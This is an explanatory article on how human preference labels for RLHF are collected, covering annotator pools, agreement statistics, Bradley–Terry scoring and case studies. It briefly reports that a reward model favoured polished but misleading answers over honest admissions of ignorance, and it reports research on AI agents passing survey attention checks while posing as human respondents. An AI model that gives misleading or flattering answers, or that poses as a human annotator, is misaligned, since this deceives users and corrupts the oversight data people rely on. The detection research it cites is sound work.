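# Collecting human feedback on language model outputs: annotator pools, limits per annotator, double annotation and skips

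## How a preference-annotation campaign works

In preference annotation, people judge which of two language model answers is better. Developers use these judgements to train models to give answers that people prefer, and to rank finished models. Training on these judgements is part of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which helped turn raw text predictors into assistants such as ChatGPT. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides RLHF into three steps. Developers first train a model to follow requests, then collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, and finally adjust the language model so that its answers score higher on the reward model.

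A preference-annotation campaign is an organised effort to collect human judgements on language model outputs, with a task, a budget and a group of people, called annotators. The annotator pool is everyone who may take part. An item, or comparison, is one prompt with two model answers, and a label is one annotator's judgement on one item.

### One comparison from start to finish

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a campaign at the chip maker NVIDIA in unusual detail. The team took prompts from ShareGPT and WildChat-1M, two public collections of real conversations with chatbots, and sampled them by language or by topic and complexity. Two different models from a group of 17 then answered each prompt. In conversations with several turns, annotators read the earlier turns but judged only the last answer. They were allowed to search the internet to check a claim,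 but not to consult a language model.

Annotators should not know which model wrote which answer. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), 16 annotators saw two research reports side by side under neutral names, and the organisers had removed every detail that could reveal the source. The answers should also appear in random order, as they do on the platform described in *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026), because some people favour whichever answer comes first. The average label is a rough check for this bias. On NVIDIA's scale, which runs from −3 (the first answer is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), the average over the whole dataset was −0.003, with a standard deviation of 1.950.

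Answer formats differ between campaigns. In the research-report campaign, annotators had to choose one of the two texts and give their main reason in a short text field. NVIDIA offered six grades of preference without a midpoint, plus an option for "neither response is valid", and asked for a justification of one or two sentences. Lambert notes that an even number of grades rules out ties, and that developers often reduce graded labels to "A" or "B" before training.

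When several people label the same item, the campaign needs a way to combine their labels. NVIDIA collected three to five labels per item, kept the three closest to one another, averaged them and rounded the result. It discarded items where those three still differed widely. Items that averaged out to zero stayed in the public dataset, but NVIDIA did not train its reward models on them.

A preference label records only which answer is better, and Lambert points out that both answers may be wrong. He also advises buyers to collect comparisons on answers from the model family they are currently training, so a campaign tends to run in rounds. In his example of a small contract, worth about $500,000, the vendor delivers weekly batches over six weeks, and the buyer should expect to throw away more of the early batches than the late ones.

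### From labels to scores

A reward model learns from comparisons to predict which answer people prefer. It takes in a prompt and an answer and puts out a single number, the score r. The usual link between scores and labels is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

If answer A scores 2 and answer B scores 1, the difference is 1 and the formula gives 0.73, so about 73 annotators in 100 should pick A. Scores of 102 and 101 would give the same result, because only the difference matters. During training, each label adds a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the chosen answer. Here, a label for A adds 0.31 and a label for B adds 1.31. Training adjusts the scores to reduce the total penalty. Ranking models works the same way, with one score per model instead of one per answer.

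If many annotators labelled this one pair, the fitted difference would approach the logarithm of the odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the share of labels for A. If one label in five were random, A would win 0.8 × 0.73 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.685 of the time, and the fitted difference would fall from 1 to 0.78. A would still rank higher, but it would take more than one and a half times as many labels to establish this with the same confidence.

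Suppose instead that annotators are biased towards length, and one label in five goes to the longer answer regardless of quality. The fitted difference rises to 1.29 if A is longer and falls to 0.34 if B is longer. Two equally good answers of unequal length end up 0.41 apart. A language model that learns from such scores will drift towards longer answers, and a larger campaign with the same annotators would only measure the wrong difference more precisely. Showing the answers in random order turns a bias towards position into noise, because an annotator who always clicks on the first answer will pick A about half the time and favour neither model.

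Experiments with artificial noise broadly support this account of random errors. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), reward models averaged 0.804 accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test set, when 25% of their training labels were replaced with random ones. The average was 0.757 with 50% random labels and 0.722 with 75%. It came close to guessing, at 0.532, only when all the labels were random. (Wang and colleagues consider RewardBench too easy and too full of artefacts to separate today's best reward models, but it is adequate for this kind of comparison.) *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) reports that accuracy held up when a moderate share of chosen and rejected answers were swapped at random. The calibration error, meaning the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, even fell from 0.183 to 0.086 when 30% of the labels were wrong. Smaller score differences would produce this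 pattern, at least in a model that was overconfident to begin with.

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), noise changed 33.6% of 300,000 simulated labels. The predicted learning trend persisted with a slightly looser fit, and the researchers suspect that more comparisons are needed to average out the noise. Real errors are also unlikely to be spread evenly across pairs. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) simulates annotators who err more often when the two answers are close in quality, an assumption taken from psychology. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) calculates that, under such a model, noise that halves every difference in quality lowers annotators' accuracy on a pair from 90% to 75%.

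### Four choices and one budget

Whoever runs a campaign has to settle four things:

- who may join the annotator pool;
- how many items one annotator may label (the cap);
- how many annotators label each item;
- whether an annotator may skip an item, that is, pass over it without a judgement.

A campaign that collects K labels for each of N items needs N × K labels in total. If each annotator may give at most c labels, the campaign needs at least N × K / c annotators.

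Double annotation of 10,000 items, with two labels per item, requires 20,000 labels. If each annotator can provide at most 200, the campaign needs at least 100 annotators. Either halving the cap or collecting four labels per item doubles that minimum to 200. These minimums assume that every annotator reaches the cap, which rarely happens. If annotators average 50 labels each, the original campaign needs 400 people. Skipped items don't count as labels, but they take up an annotator's time, and someone else must then supply the missing label.

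NVIDIA's published dataset has 40,476 items, each with three to five labels. That makes 121,428 to 202,380 labels from more than 6,400 annotators, or roughly 19 to 32 per person, not counting discarded items. With three labels per item, a cap of 10 labels per annotator would have required at least 12,143 annotators, nearly twice as many as took part. Recruiting enough people for the specialised items would have been difficult, since NVIDIA wanted annotators with relevant degrees for science questions and software engineering work experience for code.

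### Measuring agreement

When two people label the same items, the simplest measure of consistency is the agreement rate, the share of items on which both choose the same answer. Suppose two annotators label the same 100 items, and in each item answer A comes from a new model and answer B from an old one.

| | Annotator 2 picks A | Annotator 2 picks B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 picks A | 60 | 15 | 75 |
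| Annotator 1 picks B | 10 | 15 | 25 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

They agree on 60 + 15 = 75 items, a rate of 75%. But both pick A most of the time, and two people who picked A that often without reading anything would agree on many items too. The expected rate is 0.75 × 0.70 + 0.25 × 0.30 = 0.60. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room the annotators have filled:

kappa = (0.75 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) = 0.375

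A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If both annotators had split their choices evenly between A and B, the same 75% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.50. Krippendorff's alpha is similar but starts from disagreement and pools everyone's labels, so it also works with many annotators who have each labelled different items. In this example, alpha is about 0.38. Weighted versions for graded answers count a disagreement between "much better" and "much worse" more heavily than one between neighbouring grades.

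Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, cite an earlier count of 22 published agreement measures, many of them mathematically equivalent, and find no settled threshold for a "good" value. They also stress that high agreement doesn't make annotations valid, since annotators may all misread an instruction in the same way. In the length example above, a pool in which everyone favoured long answers would have very high agreement.

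Filtering also changes the agreement figures. Wang and colleagues report a weighted kappa of 0.890 for NVIDIA's dataset and partly credit their strict recruitment. But they computed it after removing outlying labels and items with large disagreements, which necessarily raises agreement. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) used the individual labels of HelpSteer2, an earlier NVIDIA dataset, and found a weighted kappa of 0.389. For MultiPref, a dataset with four labels on each of about 10,000 items, it was 0.268. The items and scales differ, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of filtering, but the lower figures are probably closer to how much annotators agree before filtering.

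### Why annotators disagree

Annotators can disagree for at least three reasons, and each calls for a different response. An annotator may fail to follow the instructions because of tiredness, haste or a shortcut such as judging by keywords. Training, feedback or removing careless annotators can reduce these slips. The instructions may also be unclear, so that two careful people reasonably interpret the task differently. The organiser then has to rewrite the guidelines, because removing annotators won't help. Finally, both annotators may understand the task but prefer different answers because their tastes differ.

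Harvey and colleagues call these cases error, ambiguity and subjectivity. They distinguish a further case, in which the item lacks the information needed for a judgement, and warn against treating all disagreement as error. They cite research on annotation managers who responded to widespread disagreement by rejecting the work of many annotators and declining to pay them, although disagreement on that scale more likely meant that the task was faulty.

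Zhang and colleagues found that annotators' preferences diverged on 39% of the items in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2, not counting cases where everyone reported only ties or slight preferences. They read samples of these items and noted the reasons for disagreement, often several per item. The most common reason was the length of the answers, at 38% in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. For example, one prompt asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift, and annotators had to choose between an answer of 356 words and one of 53. Underspecified prompts accounted for 20% and 22%. Errors in the answers, which annotators can miss or weigh differently, accounted for 14% and 24%. Classifying the reasons takes judgement, and when three of the researchers classified the same 50 items from each dataset, their kappa was just under 0.6. Still, carelessness probably does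 not explain most of the disagreement.

Showing an annotator the same item again some weeks later can help distinguish slips from differences in taste, because a slip should often disappear on the second attempt while a taste should persist. Harvey and colleagues cite a search of more than 80,000 computational linguistics papers, of which only 56 reported such a check.

The Bradley–Terry formula does not distinguish between these causes. If 60% of people like the longer of two otherwise equal answers and 40% like the shorter, the fitted difference is 0.41, the same as the biased labels produced in the earlier example. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) therefore describes the pooled score as the outcome of an aggregation rule, which depends on how the campaign sampled people, and not as a neutral "human preference". Majority voting before training makes the problem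 worse. On MultiPref items that most annotators had called a tie, Zhang and colleagues' reward model gave the answer it scored higher a probability of 0.66 when trained on majority labels and 0.58 when trained on every individual label. Both versions favoured one answer about as strongly on items where annotators disagreed as on items where they agreed.

Whether disagreement between annotators is a defect depends on what the organiser wants from them. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles: annotators may extend the designers' own judgement to new cases, supply evidence about some fact, or exercise authority as representatives of the public. High agreement is a sensible goal when annotators stand in for the designers or report on an objective fact, but not when the campaign is meant to record what a population prefers, because a divided population should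 produce divided labels.

### Human labels in 2025 and 2026

Language models now produce many preference labels, at a far lower price than human annotators. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels have high noise and low bias, while model labels have low noise and high bias. More data averages out noise but not bias, so human labels could be better in the long run. The rule is a generalisation, though, and Lambert also lists a preference for longer and more flattering answers among the faults of human data. He recommends that newcomers start with model labels, and he cites work in which models label most items and people label the difficult ones.

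Developers still pay for human judgement where no program can check the answer or where the task calls for special knowledge. NVIDIA used annotators for general requests, science, code and 13 languages other than English, and according to Lambert it trains its Nemotron models on a mixture of human preferences and model feedback. *PLLuM* (2025) describes a human-labelled preference corpus for a family of Polish models, for which only specially trained staff handled toxic or controversial prompts. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8, as excerpted by ConductAtlas, lists preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing as work for people on data-work platforms. Anthropic's later card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 also has a section on crowd workers.

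Little is known about how many labels the large developers buy or from whom. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites an analysis finding that, after 2022, the makers of major models virtually stopped reporting their annotators' backgrounds and training. Lambert (September 2026 edition) knows of no open model whose makers have released all their human preference data along with the methods used to collect it.

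## Open, screened and sampled annotator pools

Organisers fill annotator pools in three main ways. Anyone who meets minimal conditions, such as having an account or speaking the right language, can join an open pool. Only people who pass a test or do well in a trial can join a screened pool. To build a sampled pool, organisers choose a population, such as the adults of one country, and recruit people until the pool resembles it in age, gender or other traits.

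Each method excludes some people. Open pools miss those who never heard of the project or didn't want to join. Screening removes people who do badly on the test, either because they are careless or because they see things differently from whoever wrote it. Sampling excludes people once their group is full, even if they might have judged well. Many campaigns combine two of these methods, and practices described as "open" vary widely.

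### Degrees of openness

OpenAssistant, a volunteer project of the German non-profit LAION, had an almost fully open annotator pool. Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues (2023) report in *OpenAssistant Conversations* that more than 13,500 people contributed through a website, where they wrote prompts, answered them as the assistant, rated messages and ranked competing answers. The organisers controlled quality mainly after people had joined. Contributors earned points when others ranked their answers highly, and moderators could delete everything a person had written.

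*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes Chatbot Arena, also known as LMArena, as a public website where volunteers interact with two anonymous models and vote for one. The paper groups it with OpenAssistant as crowdsourcing, but the two probably attract different people. OpenAssistant asked people to contribute to a shared dataset, whereas a visitor to a voting site may only want to try out some models.

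Paid platforms are harder to classify as open or screened. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes an early campaign at Anthropic that relied largely on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a marketplace for small online tasks. The team experimented with opening the work to the platform's general and international workforce. Spot-checks suggested considerably lower data quality, though the team made no systematic study. For the main campaign it invited only workers in the United States who held the platform's "master" qualification. Anthropic set no entrance test of its own, but the platform had already screened these workers.

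The term "unscreened" is similarly ambiguous in OpenAI's InstructGPT project. The unscreened annotators did not take OpenAI's test, but they came from the same two vendors as the screened ones and had signed up for freelance or data-labelling work.

A single term such as "open" or "screened" gives little information about an annotator pool. A useful description covers how people heard about the work, what conditions they had to meet, whether they took a test, whom the organiser later removed, and who did most of the labelling.

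### Anthropic's trial on the job

In Anthropic's campaign, workers chatted with a model and chose between two answers at each turn. Bai and colleagues suspected that people who wrote well and held interesting conversations would also judge answers better, so they checked the workers' writing and did not filter workers by label quality.

The team evaluated only the most prolific workers, roughly 20 people who had supplied about 80% of the data, on how sophisticated and varied their dialogues were. The best went onto a list of "select" workers, who stayed with the project throughout. The team banned a small number of others for very poor work and hired additional freelancers on Upwork after similarly light vetting.

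This procedure takes little reading, since the conversations of 20 people make up most of the dataset. But workers are filtered by how much they label before anyone checks quality, so a careful worker who labels slowly may never be considered.

Checking the writing also made sense because the workers wrote the prompts as well as the labels, and someone who asks dull questions produces dull items, however good their judgement. The campaign did not establish whether good writers also give better labels. Anthropic researchers labelled about 320 items themselves and agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time, but this figure does not compare good writers with bad ones. If both sides chose each answer about equally often, 63% agreement corresponds to a kappa of just 0.26. The team called the agreement poor compared with similar projects, but suspected that the sample was unrepresentative,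 because their reward model was also several percentage points less accurate on those items than on the full test set.

The largest reward model trained on these labels agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did, as one would expect if some of the crowdworkers' disagreement was noise that averaged out in training. It also scored 86% on a test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, compared with a mean human score of 75% that Bai and colleagues cite from another team. But Anthropic researchers wrote the test, so a high score partly reflects how closely the model matches their standards.

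In its worst mistakes on that test, the model scored polished but misleading answers far above honest admissions of ignorance. It may have learned this from the labels of the crowdworkers, who had a related weakness and often preferred answers with web links that did not work. Another possible explanation, according to the researchers, is that they wrote the misleading answers themselves, while the reward model had only seen text produced by models.

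### OpenAI's screening test

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe a more deliberate selection. To train InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that follows instructions, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and the data-labelling company Scale AI. Candidates first went through four checks:

- They flagged sensitive text, and the researchers compared the flags with their own.
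- They ranked several model answers, again for comparison with the researchers' rankings.
- They wrote answers to sensitive prompts, which the researchers graded from 1 to 7.
- They named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise sensitive speech.

The last question was a substitute for choosing people by demographic group, which the team said it could not do for legal reasons. The guideline for passing was 75% agreement on both the flags and the rankings, and a grade of 6 for the written answers, but the final choice was subjective. OpenAI kept the group small so researchers could stay in close contact with it.

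The screened contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time (±1.5 points). A second group, which had not taken the screening test and supplied no training data, agreed 77.3% of the time (±1.3 points). The 4.7-point gap is too large to be explained by sampling error in the labels.

The comparison shows that a group can reach fairly high agreement without the screening test, at least when it comes from established vendors. It does not show that screening made the annotators worse, because OpenAI did not assign people to the two groups at random. Agreement also depends on the items. If the second group compared models that differed more in quality, its choices were easier, and that alone would raise its agreement. The test also measured how closely candidates matched the researchers and how well they handled sensitive material. An annotator who notices a subtle insult that others miss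 will lower the agreement rate while doing what OpenAI wanted.

Other results from the same project are more direct evidence on whether a small screened pool has unusual tastes. The unscreened group preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the contractors who had supplied the training data. This is reassuring, but the comparison was easy, since annotators preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. A narrow pool could agree with other annotators on that comparison and still have unusual views about politics or manners.

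Ouyang and colleagues also divided their labelers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted the choices of the groups they were trained on with 72.4% accuracy and those of the left-out group with 69.6%. Most of what the models learned therefore carried over to other labelers in the pool. But if all five groups had passed the same test, the experiment gives little evidence about people who would have failed it.

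### What a test does to dissent

A screening test that requires agreement with the researchers can remove people who answer honestly but have different tastes. Suppose candidates label 40 comparisons and must match the researchers on at least 30. Among the candidates, 70% have tastes close to the researchers' and agree with them on 80% of comparisons, on average. The other 30% have different tastes and agree on 65%. About 84% of the first group will pass, but only 12% of the second. The second group therefore shrinks from 30% of the candidates to about 6% of the pool.

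A candidate who shares the researchers' tastes but guesses on half the items has an expected agreement of 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.65, the same as the careful dissenter. Researchers cannot tell the two apart from the score alone, although showing candidates some items twice would help. OpenAI's cutoffs were soft and agreement was only one of its criteria, so the effect on its pool may have been much smaller than in this example.

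A test with objectively correct answers avoids much of this problem. An organiser can check whether candidates notice a false date, a broken link or an ignored instruction without asking which style they prefer. Such a test is less useful when the campaign is about taste, because few questions may have a correct answer.

### Recruiting to match a population

Later campaigns put more effort into selecting and profiling annotators. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), researchers recruited 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers from many countries, including two samples matched to the census populations of the United Kingdom and the United States. Participants first filled in a survey about their background, their familiarity with language models and how they wanted the models to behave. Every rating links to a pseudonymous profile, so users of the data can compare preferences across groups.

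Meta's Community Alignment dataset, described in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026), contains 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Of these comparisons, 66% are in languages other than English. The team hired annotators through a data-labelling platform at $28 to $90 an hour, depending on country and education, and asked them to choose the answer they preferred. All annotators completed training and attention tests, so the pool was screened as well as partly sampled. Attention tests can remove people who don't read the answers without penalising anyone for an unusual preference.

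In both datasets, only part of the pool matches a population. According to Meta's comparison, the balanced British and American samples in PRISM contain 473 of the 1,500 participants. In Community Alignment, 2,215 of the 3,603 annotators belong to subsets balanced by age, gender and ethnicity. Zhang and colleagues use the word "representative" only for a separate survey of 15,000 people by the polling company YouGov, not for these subsets. The survey also matched education and region, and race in the United States only.

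A pool can match a population on the traits the organiser measured and still differ on others. People who do paid tasks online may be more comfortable with technology than their neighbours of the same age and gender. In many countries, PRISM's language requirement favours people with more schooling.

The Meta team also found a limit on what any annotator pool can achieve. In its YouGov survey, people within each country differed widely in the values they preferred in an answer, such as religious tradition or secular reasoning. The 21 language models it tested differed much less. When a model produced four ordinary answers to the same prompt, on average only 15% of these sets included an answer that leaned towards traditional values.

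The team then took PRISM's prompts and original answers and replaced the human labels with those of a language model judge that always favoured one value. Fine-tuning language models on these labels barely moved them towards that value, with results close to chance. When the team instead had a single model write four answers reflecting diverse values, the fine-tuned models beat their original versions in about 70–90% of comparisons. The judge made some errors, but it was the same in both conditions. Even with a perfectly representative pool of annotators, an organiser can learn little about how the public differs if the answers in each pair express the same outlook.

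### Who comes forward

Who joins an open pool depends largely on how people are recruited, so a few enthusiastic supporters can change the make-up of a pool of thousands. Kilcher and colleagues found that English and Spanish messages dominated OpenAssistant's dataset. They attribute the English share to the project's origins in the English-speaking open-source community and the Spanish share to publicity from well-known figures in Spanish-speaking machine learning. *Reflections and New Directions* instead ranks German second, but the project's own account is more reliable.

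Of the 270 contributors who answered a survey, 89.1% identified as male, and the median age was 26. The respondents were only about 2% of all contributors, and the organisers had advertised the survey on the project's Discord chat server. They were probably the most active members, so the figures may be wrong for the whole pool. The figures could still be a fair guide to the people who contributed most, since a small number of users produced a significant part of the dataset.

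Volunteers also choose which tasks to do once they have joined. So many wrote opening prompts for OpenAssistant that it had to hold a lottery to decide which ones to continue. In the full dataset, 52,159 of 66,497 conversations consist of a single prompt that was still waiting in the lottery. Ranking answers doesn't appear from the data to have attracted a similar surplus of volunteers, so an organiser who needs rankings can't rely on enough people choosing that task.

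Self-selection can bias the scores. If a population has two equally large groups, and 40% of the first and 60% of the second prefer answer A to answer B, the population as a whole is evenly divided. But if 90% of the annotators come from the first group, A wins 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 42% of the labels. The fitted Bradley–Terry difference is then ln(0.42 / 0.58) = −0.32 instead of zero, and more volunteers from the same source will not correct it.

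An organiser who knows which group each annotator belongs to can reweight the labels. Counting each label from the first group as 0.5 / 0.9 = 0.56 and each label from the second as 0.5 / 0.1 = 5 restores the even split, but makes the result less precise. With 10,000 labels, the 1,000 from the second group carry half the total weight, and the whole set is only about as precise as 3,600 equally weighted labels. Reweighting also assumes that the few members of the second group who joined think like the rest of that group. Profiles like those in PRISM provide the group information needed for reweighting, but they can't correct for differences between the members who joined and those who didn't.

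### Arguments for and against an open pool

The most obvious advantage of an open pool is breadth. OpenAssistant collected messages in 35 languages from thousands of people, while OpenAI's InstructGPT labelers were about 40 people working almost entirely in English. But a large pool is not necessarily varied. The InstructGPT team seems to have had a better balance of men and women than OpenAssistant's pool of more than 13,500. Of the 19 InstructGPT labelers who answered a demographic survey, about half were men, and the most common nationalities were Filipino, Bangladeshi and American. That survey and OpenAssistant's were both small and voluntary, so the comparison is rough.

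Open recruitment can also be fast. Bai and colleagues found that MTurk workers produced data much more quickly than freelancers on Upwork, and they supplied about 80% of the total. However, the team had less trouble encouraging very high-quality conversations on Upwork, where it could pay by the hour instead of by the task. Part of the difference in speed may therefore come from how workers were paid. An organiser who recruits more openly will also need to spend some of the time saved on checking for spam and machine-written labels.

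The deeper advantage of an open pool is that no designer decides whose taste counts. A newcomer who dislikes the house style can still vote against it, whereas a test based on the researchers' own rankings would tend to exclude that person. Designers still influence an open pool, though. OpenAssistant's guidelines told contributors to make the assistant polite, helpful, concise and friendly, and the resulting models followed those guidelines closely. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their models reflect the preferences of the researchers who wrote the instructions and answered the labelers' questions, as well as those of the labelers. Even without screening, the recruitment channel affects who joins.

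The main objection to open pools is that annotators select themselves, though hired annotators do too, by joining a platform and accepting its pay. Organisers can reduce the problem by advertising in places the first wave of recruitment missed, or by collecting annotators' profiles and reweighting their feedback. But they can't tell how much of the problem remains, because they have no list of the people who stayed away. Random sampling from a list of the target population would be stronger in principle, although people can still decline the invitation.

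Critics also worry that annotators differ in skill. The usual reply is that careless errors average out over many labels, and the Anthropic reward model provides some evidence for this. But averaging does not remove errors that annotators share, such as trusting a dead link, and it does not help with items that hardly anyone in the pool can judge. If a thousand annotators don't know the correct dose of a drug, combining their votes won't reveal it, and they may all pick the answer that sounds more like a doctor wrote it.

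OpenAssistant's results do not establish how good the rankings from an open pool are. Its models trained with reinforcement learning did not improve as consistently as InstructGPT. Kilcher and colleagues suspect that at least part of the gap arose because OpenAssistant's volunteers ranked answers written by other people, while OpenAI's labelers ranked answers from OpenAI's own models.

### Matching the pool to the annotators' role

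Whether these weaknesses matter depends on the annotators' role. Coyne distinguishes three roles, which lead to different pools: extending the designers' judgement, supplying evidence, and exercising authority. Evidence can be about either facts or a community's views, so in practice there are four cases.

| Example question | Annotators' role | Suitable pool |
|---|---|---|
| Should the assistant sound excited or neutral? | Extension of the designers' judgement | Screened for agreement with the designers |
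| Is this advice about a medicine correct? | Evidence about a fact | Screened for knowledge |
| Would people here find this word offensive? | Evidence about a community's views | Sampled from that community |
| Should the assistant take a position on a disputed political question? | Authority | Random and representative, with a binding result |

A company can reasonably choose the tone of its own product, so an annotator's disagreement with the designers about tone is a reason to retrain or replace that annotator. The same policy would ruin a study of what a community finds offensive. For factual questions, a representative pool does not help if most of its members lack the necessary knowledge. Coyne adds an exception for harms that people recognise mainly through their own experience. For these, the organiser needs a diverse pool with enough people from small groups, even if that makes it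 less proportional to the population.

Coyne classifies InstructGPT as a case of extension, because OpenAI compared candidates with its own researchers and said that the models were aligned to the researchers' preferences. He thinks the question about cultural groups doesn't fit that classification, since it treats labelers as witnesses to other people's sensitivities. That criticism seems too strict. Designers may want their model to respect sensitivities they don't share, which would give them good reason to hire people who understand those sensitivities better. The 75% agreement guideline is harder to reconcile with that aim, because it could exclude people who have good reason to disagree with the researchers.

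Coyne cites the Anthropic campaign as evidence. The team largely left workers to decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, hoping for the wisdom of the crowd. Coyne objects that a shared Slack channel let the researchers' views influence the workers' judgements. Bai and colleagues describe the channel as a way to ensure fair pay and hear about problems, so any influence may have been small. The heavy reliance on about 20 people looks like a bigger problem, because the wisdom of a crowd depends on many independent judgements.

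Authority is the most demanding role. According to Coyne, annotators can gain it only as a group that represents the public, and the developer probably also has to accept their decisions as binding. The census-matched samples in PRISM partly meet the first condition. They don't meet the second, because a developer who downloads a research dataset can ignore it. Volunteers on a voting site meet neither condition, however many there are.

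Elections and open annotator pools both count only the people who take part. But electoral authorities announce an election to everyone entitled to vote, while most people affected by language models have never heard of the websites where volunteers rate them. A company that presents these volunteers' votes as the public's decision, while keeping control of the prompts, the instructions and the final model, would be shifting responsibility onto people who had little power. Coyne warns against this kind of misattribution, which is especially tempting with open pools because so many people take part.

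Most campaigns ask about several of these things at once. Picking the "better" answer can mean judging tone, accuracy, offence and politics together, and no single pool suits all four. Coyne therefore recommends separate pipelines, each with its own annotators and instructions. This costs more, and someone still has to decide how to weight the pipelines when they conflict. A cheaper option is to sort the prompts before recruiting, so that specialists see the medical questions, a sampled group sees the contested ones, and a large open pool handles everyday requests that most adults can judge.

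## Careless, automated and manipulative labels in open pools

An open pool admits people the organiser doesn't know, and some of them won't do the work as intended. Anthropic's spot-checks suggested lower quality among MTurk's general workers, but a bad label can have several causes. Some annotators click without reading. Others let a language model choose, either by pasting the text into a chatbot or by giving the whole job to an agent, a program in which a language model operates the browser. One person may run several accounts and so be counted several times. A group may agree to vote for a favoured model whatever it answers.

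Comparing annotators' labels works well for finding careless clicking, because random labels match other annotators' labels only by chance. It works much less well for the other three problems, which produce labels that follow a pattern.

### What bad labels do to preferences and agreement

Suppose 80% of careful annotators prefer answer A to answer B, and a share s of all labels is random. Random labels go to A half the time, so A's share becomes 0.8 × (1 − s) + 0.5 × s = 0.8 − 0.3s. If one label in five is random, A gets 74%. An organiser who knew s could recover the original 80% exactly, since (0.74 − 0.5 × 0.2) / 0.8 = 0.8.

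Labels that all come from one language model, one person's many accounts or an organised group have a different effect. The table shows the effect of replacing a fifth of the careful labels with such labels. The last column is the chance that two labels on the item match.

| Source of one label in five | Share for A | Agreement rate |
|---|---|---|
| Careful annotators, like the rest | 80% | 68% |
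| Random clicking | 74% | 62% |
| A source that always picks A | 84% | 73% |
| A source that always picks B | 64% | 54% |

Agreement rises when automated labels match the majority answer. A model that always picks the majority answer matches a careful annotator 80% of the time, while two careful annotators match each other only 68% of the time. An organiser who ranked annotators by agreement would put the automated accounts at the top, and might reward them with more work. If people are evenly split on an item, the same share of automated labels raises one answer's share from 50% to 60%, but raises agreement only from 50% to 52%.

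Even random clicking takes some data to detect, because a random clicker matches other people half the time. If the organiser keeps only annotators who match a careful annotator on at least 30 of 50 shared items, about 10% of random clickers will pass and about 9% of careful annotators will be rejected.

### Automated answers in online surveys

Most of the evidence on automation comes from online surveys, which recruit from some of the same platforms as annotation campaigns. Surveys often include attention checks, such as an instruction to select a particular option. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built an automated respondent that passed 99.8% of a broad set of quality checks across 6,000 trials. Panda, Chona and colleagues (2026) found in *The Race between Agentic AI Capabilities and Data Quality Control* that even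 small open models running on a single computer passed all the attention checks in a test survey. Attention checks can still catch people who aren't reading, but passing them is no longer evidence that a respondent is human.

To estimate how often AI agents take surveys, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, first tried 12 detection tests on 211 people who took a survey in person. They kept the five tests that people rarely failed and commercial agents often failed. Of the in-person participants, 2.4% failed at least one of the five. Online, the failure rate ranged from 6% on Prolific, a recruitment platform for researchers, to 41% on MTurk, which has since announced that it no longer accepts new customers.

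Other estimates of AI use on MTurk vary widely. Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, recruited 5,200 respondents from ten platforms and detected agents in 11–16% of MTurk responses, but in no more than 1% elsewhere. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, suspected 83.7% of their 49 MTurk participants of using a language model, compared with 8% of 50 on Prolific.

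These figures conflict less than they seem, because the teams counted different things. Xu and Malkin counted anyone who appeared to have had help with at least one written answer. Zhang and colleagues' tests detect odd typing and pasting as well as agents. Gordon's team looked for automated respondents, and most of those it found resembled old-fashioned bots more than language models.

Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, argue that critics of online surveys blur these differences. An agent that can complete one survey from a link may not be able to keep up a believable account on a platform that tracks devices and past behaviour. The journal that published Westwood's paper rejected the reply. One of the reply's authors, Gordon, works for Prolific and also leads the ten-platform study, and another used to advise the company. But Zhang and colleagues also found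 their lowest failure rate on Prolific, so the platform's good result doesn't rest only on research by its own staff.

People who get help from a chatbot seem to be more common than agents. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) cites a 2023 estimate that 30–40% of crowdworkers used language models to produce text, and a 2025 study in which 34% of Prolific participants said they used them to answer open questions. In a Prolific pilot described in *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* (2026), 45% of participants copied or pasted something on a page with an open question. This is at best an upper limit on chatbot use, since people also copy text for other reasons.

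### From surveys to preference labels

These findings are hard to apply to preference labels, which are mostly clicks. A more relevant result from Xu and Malkin comes from a multiple-choice question that checked whether participants had understood a paragraph. Current chatbots answered it correctly, but only 67.4% of suspected chatbot users did, compared with 90.9% of other participants. Xu and Malkin suspect that the suspected chatbot users had a model write their written answers and clicked through the multiple-choice questions carelessly.

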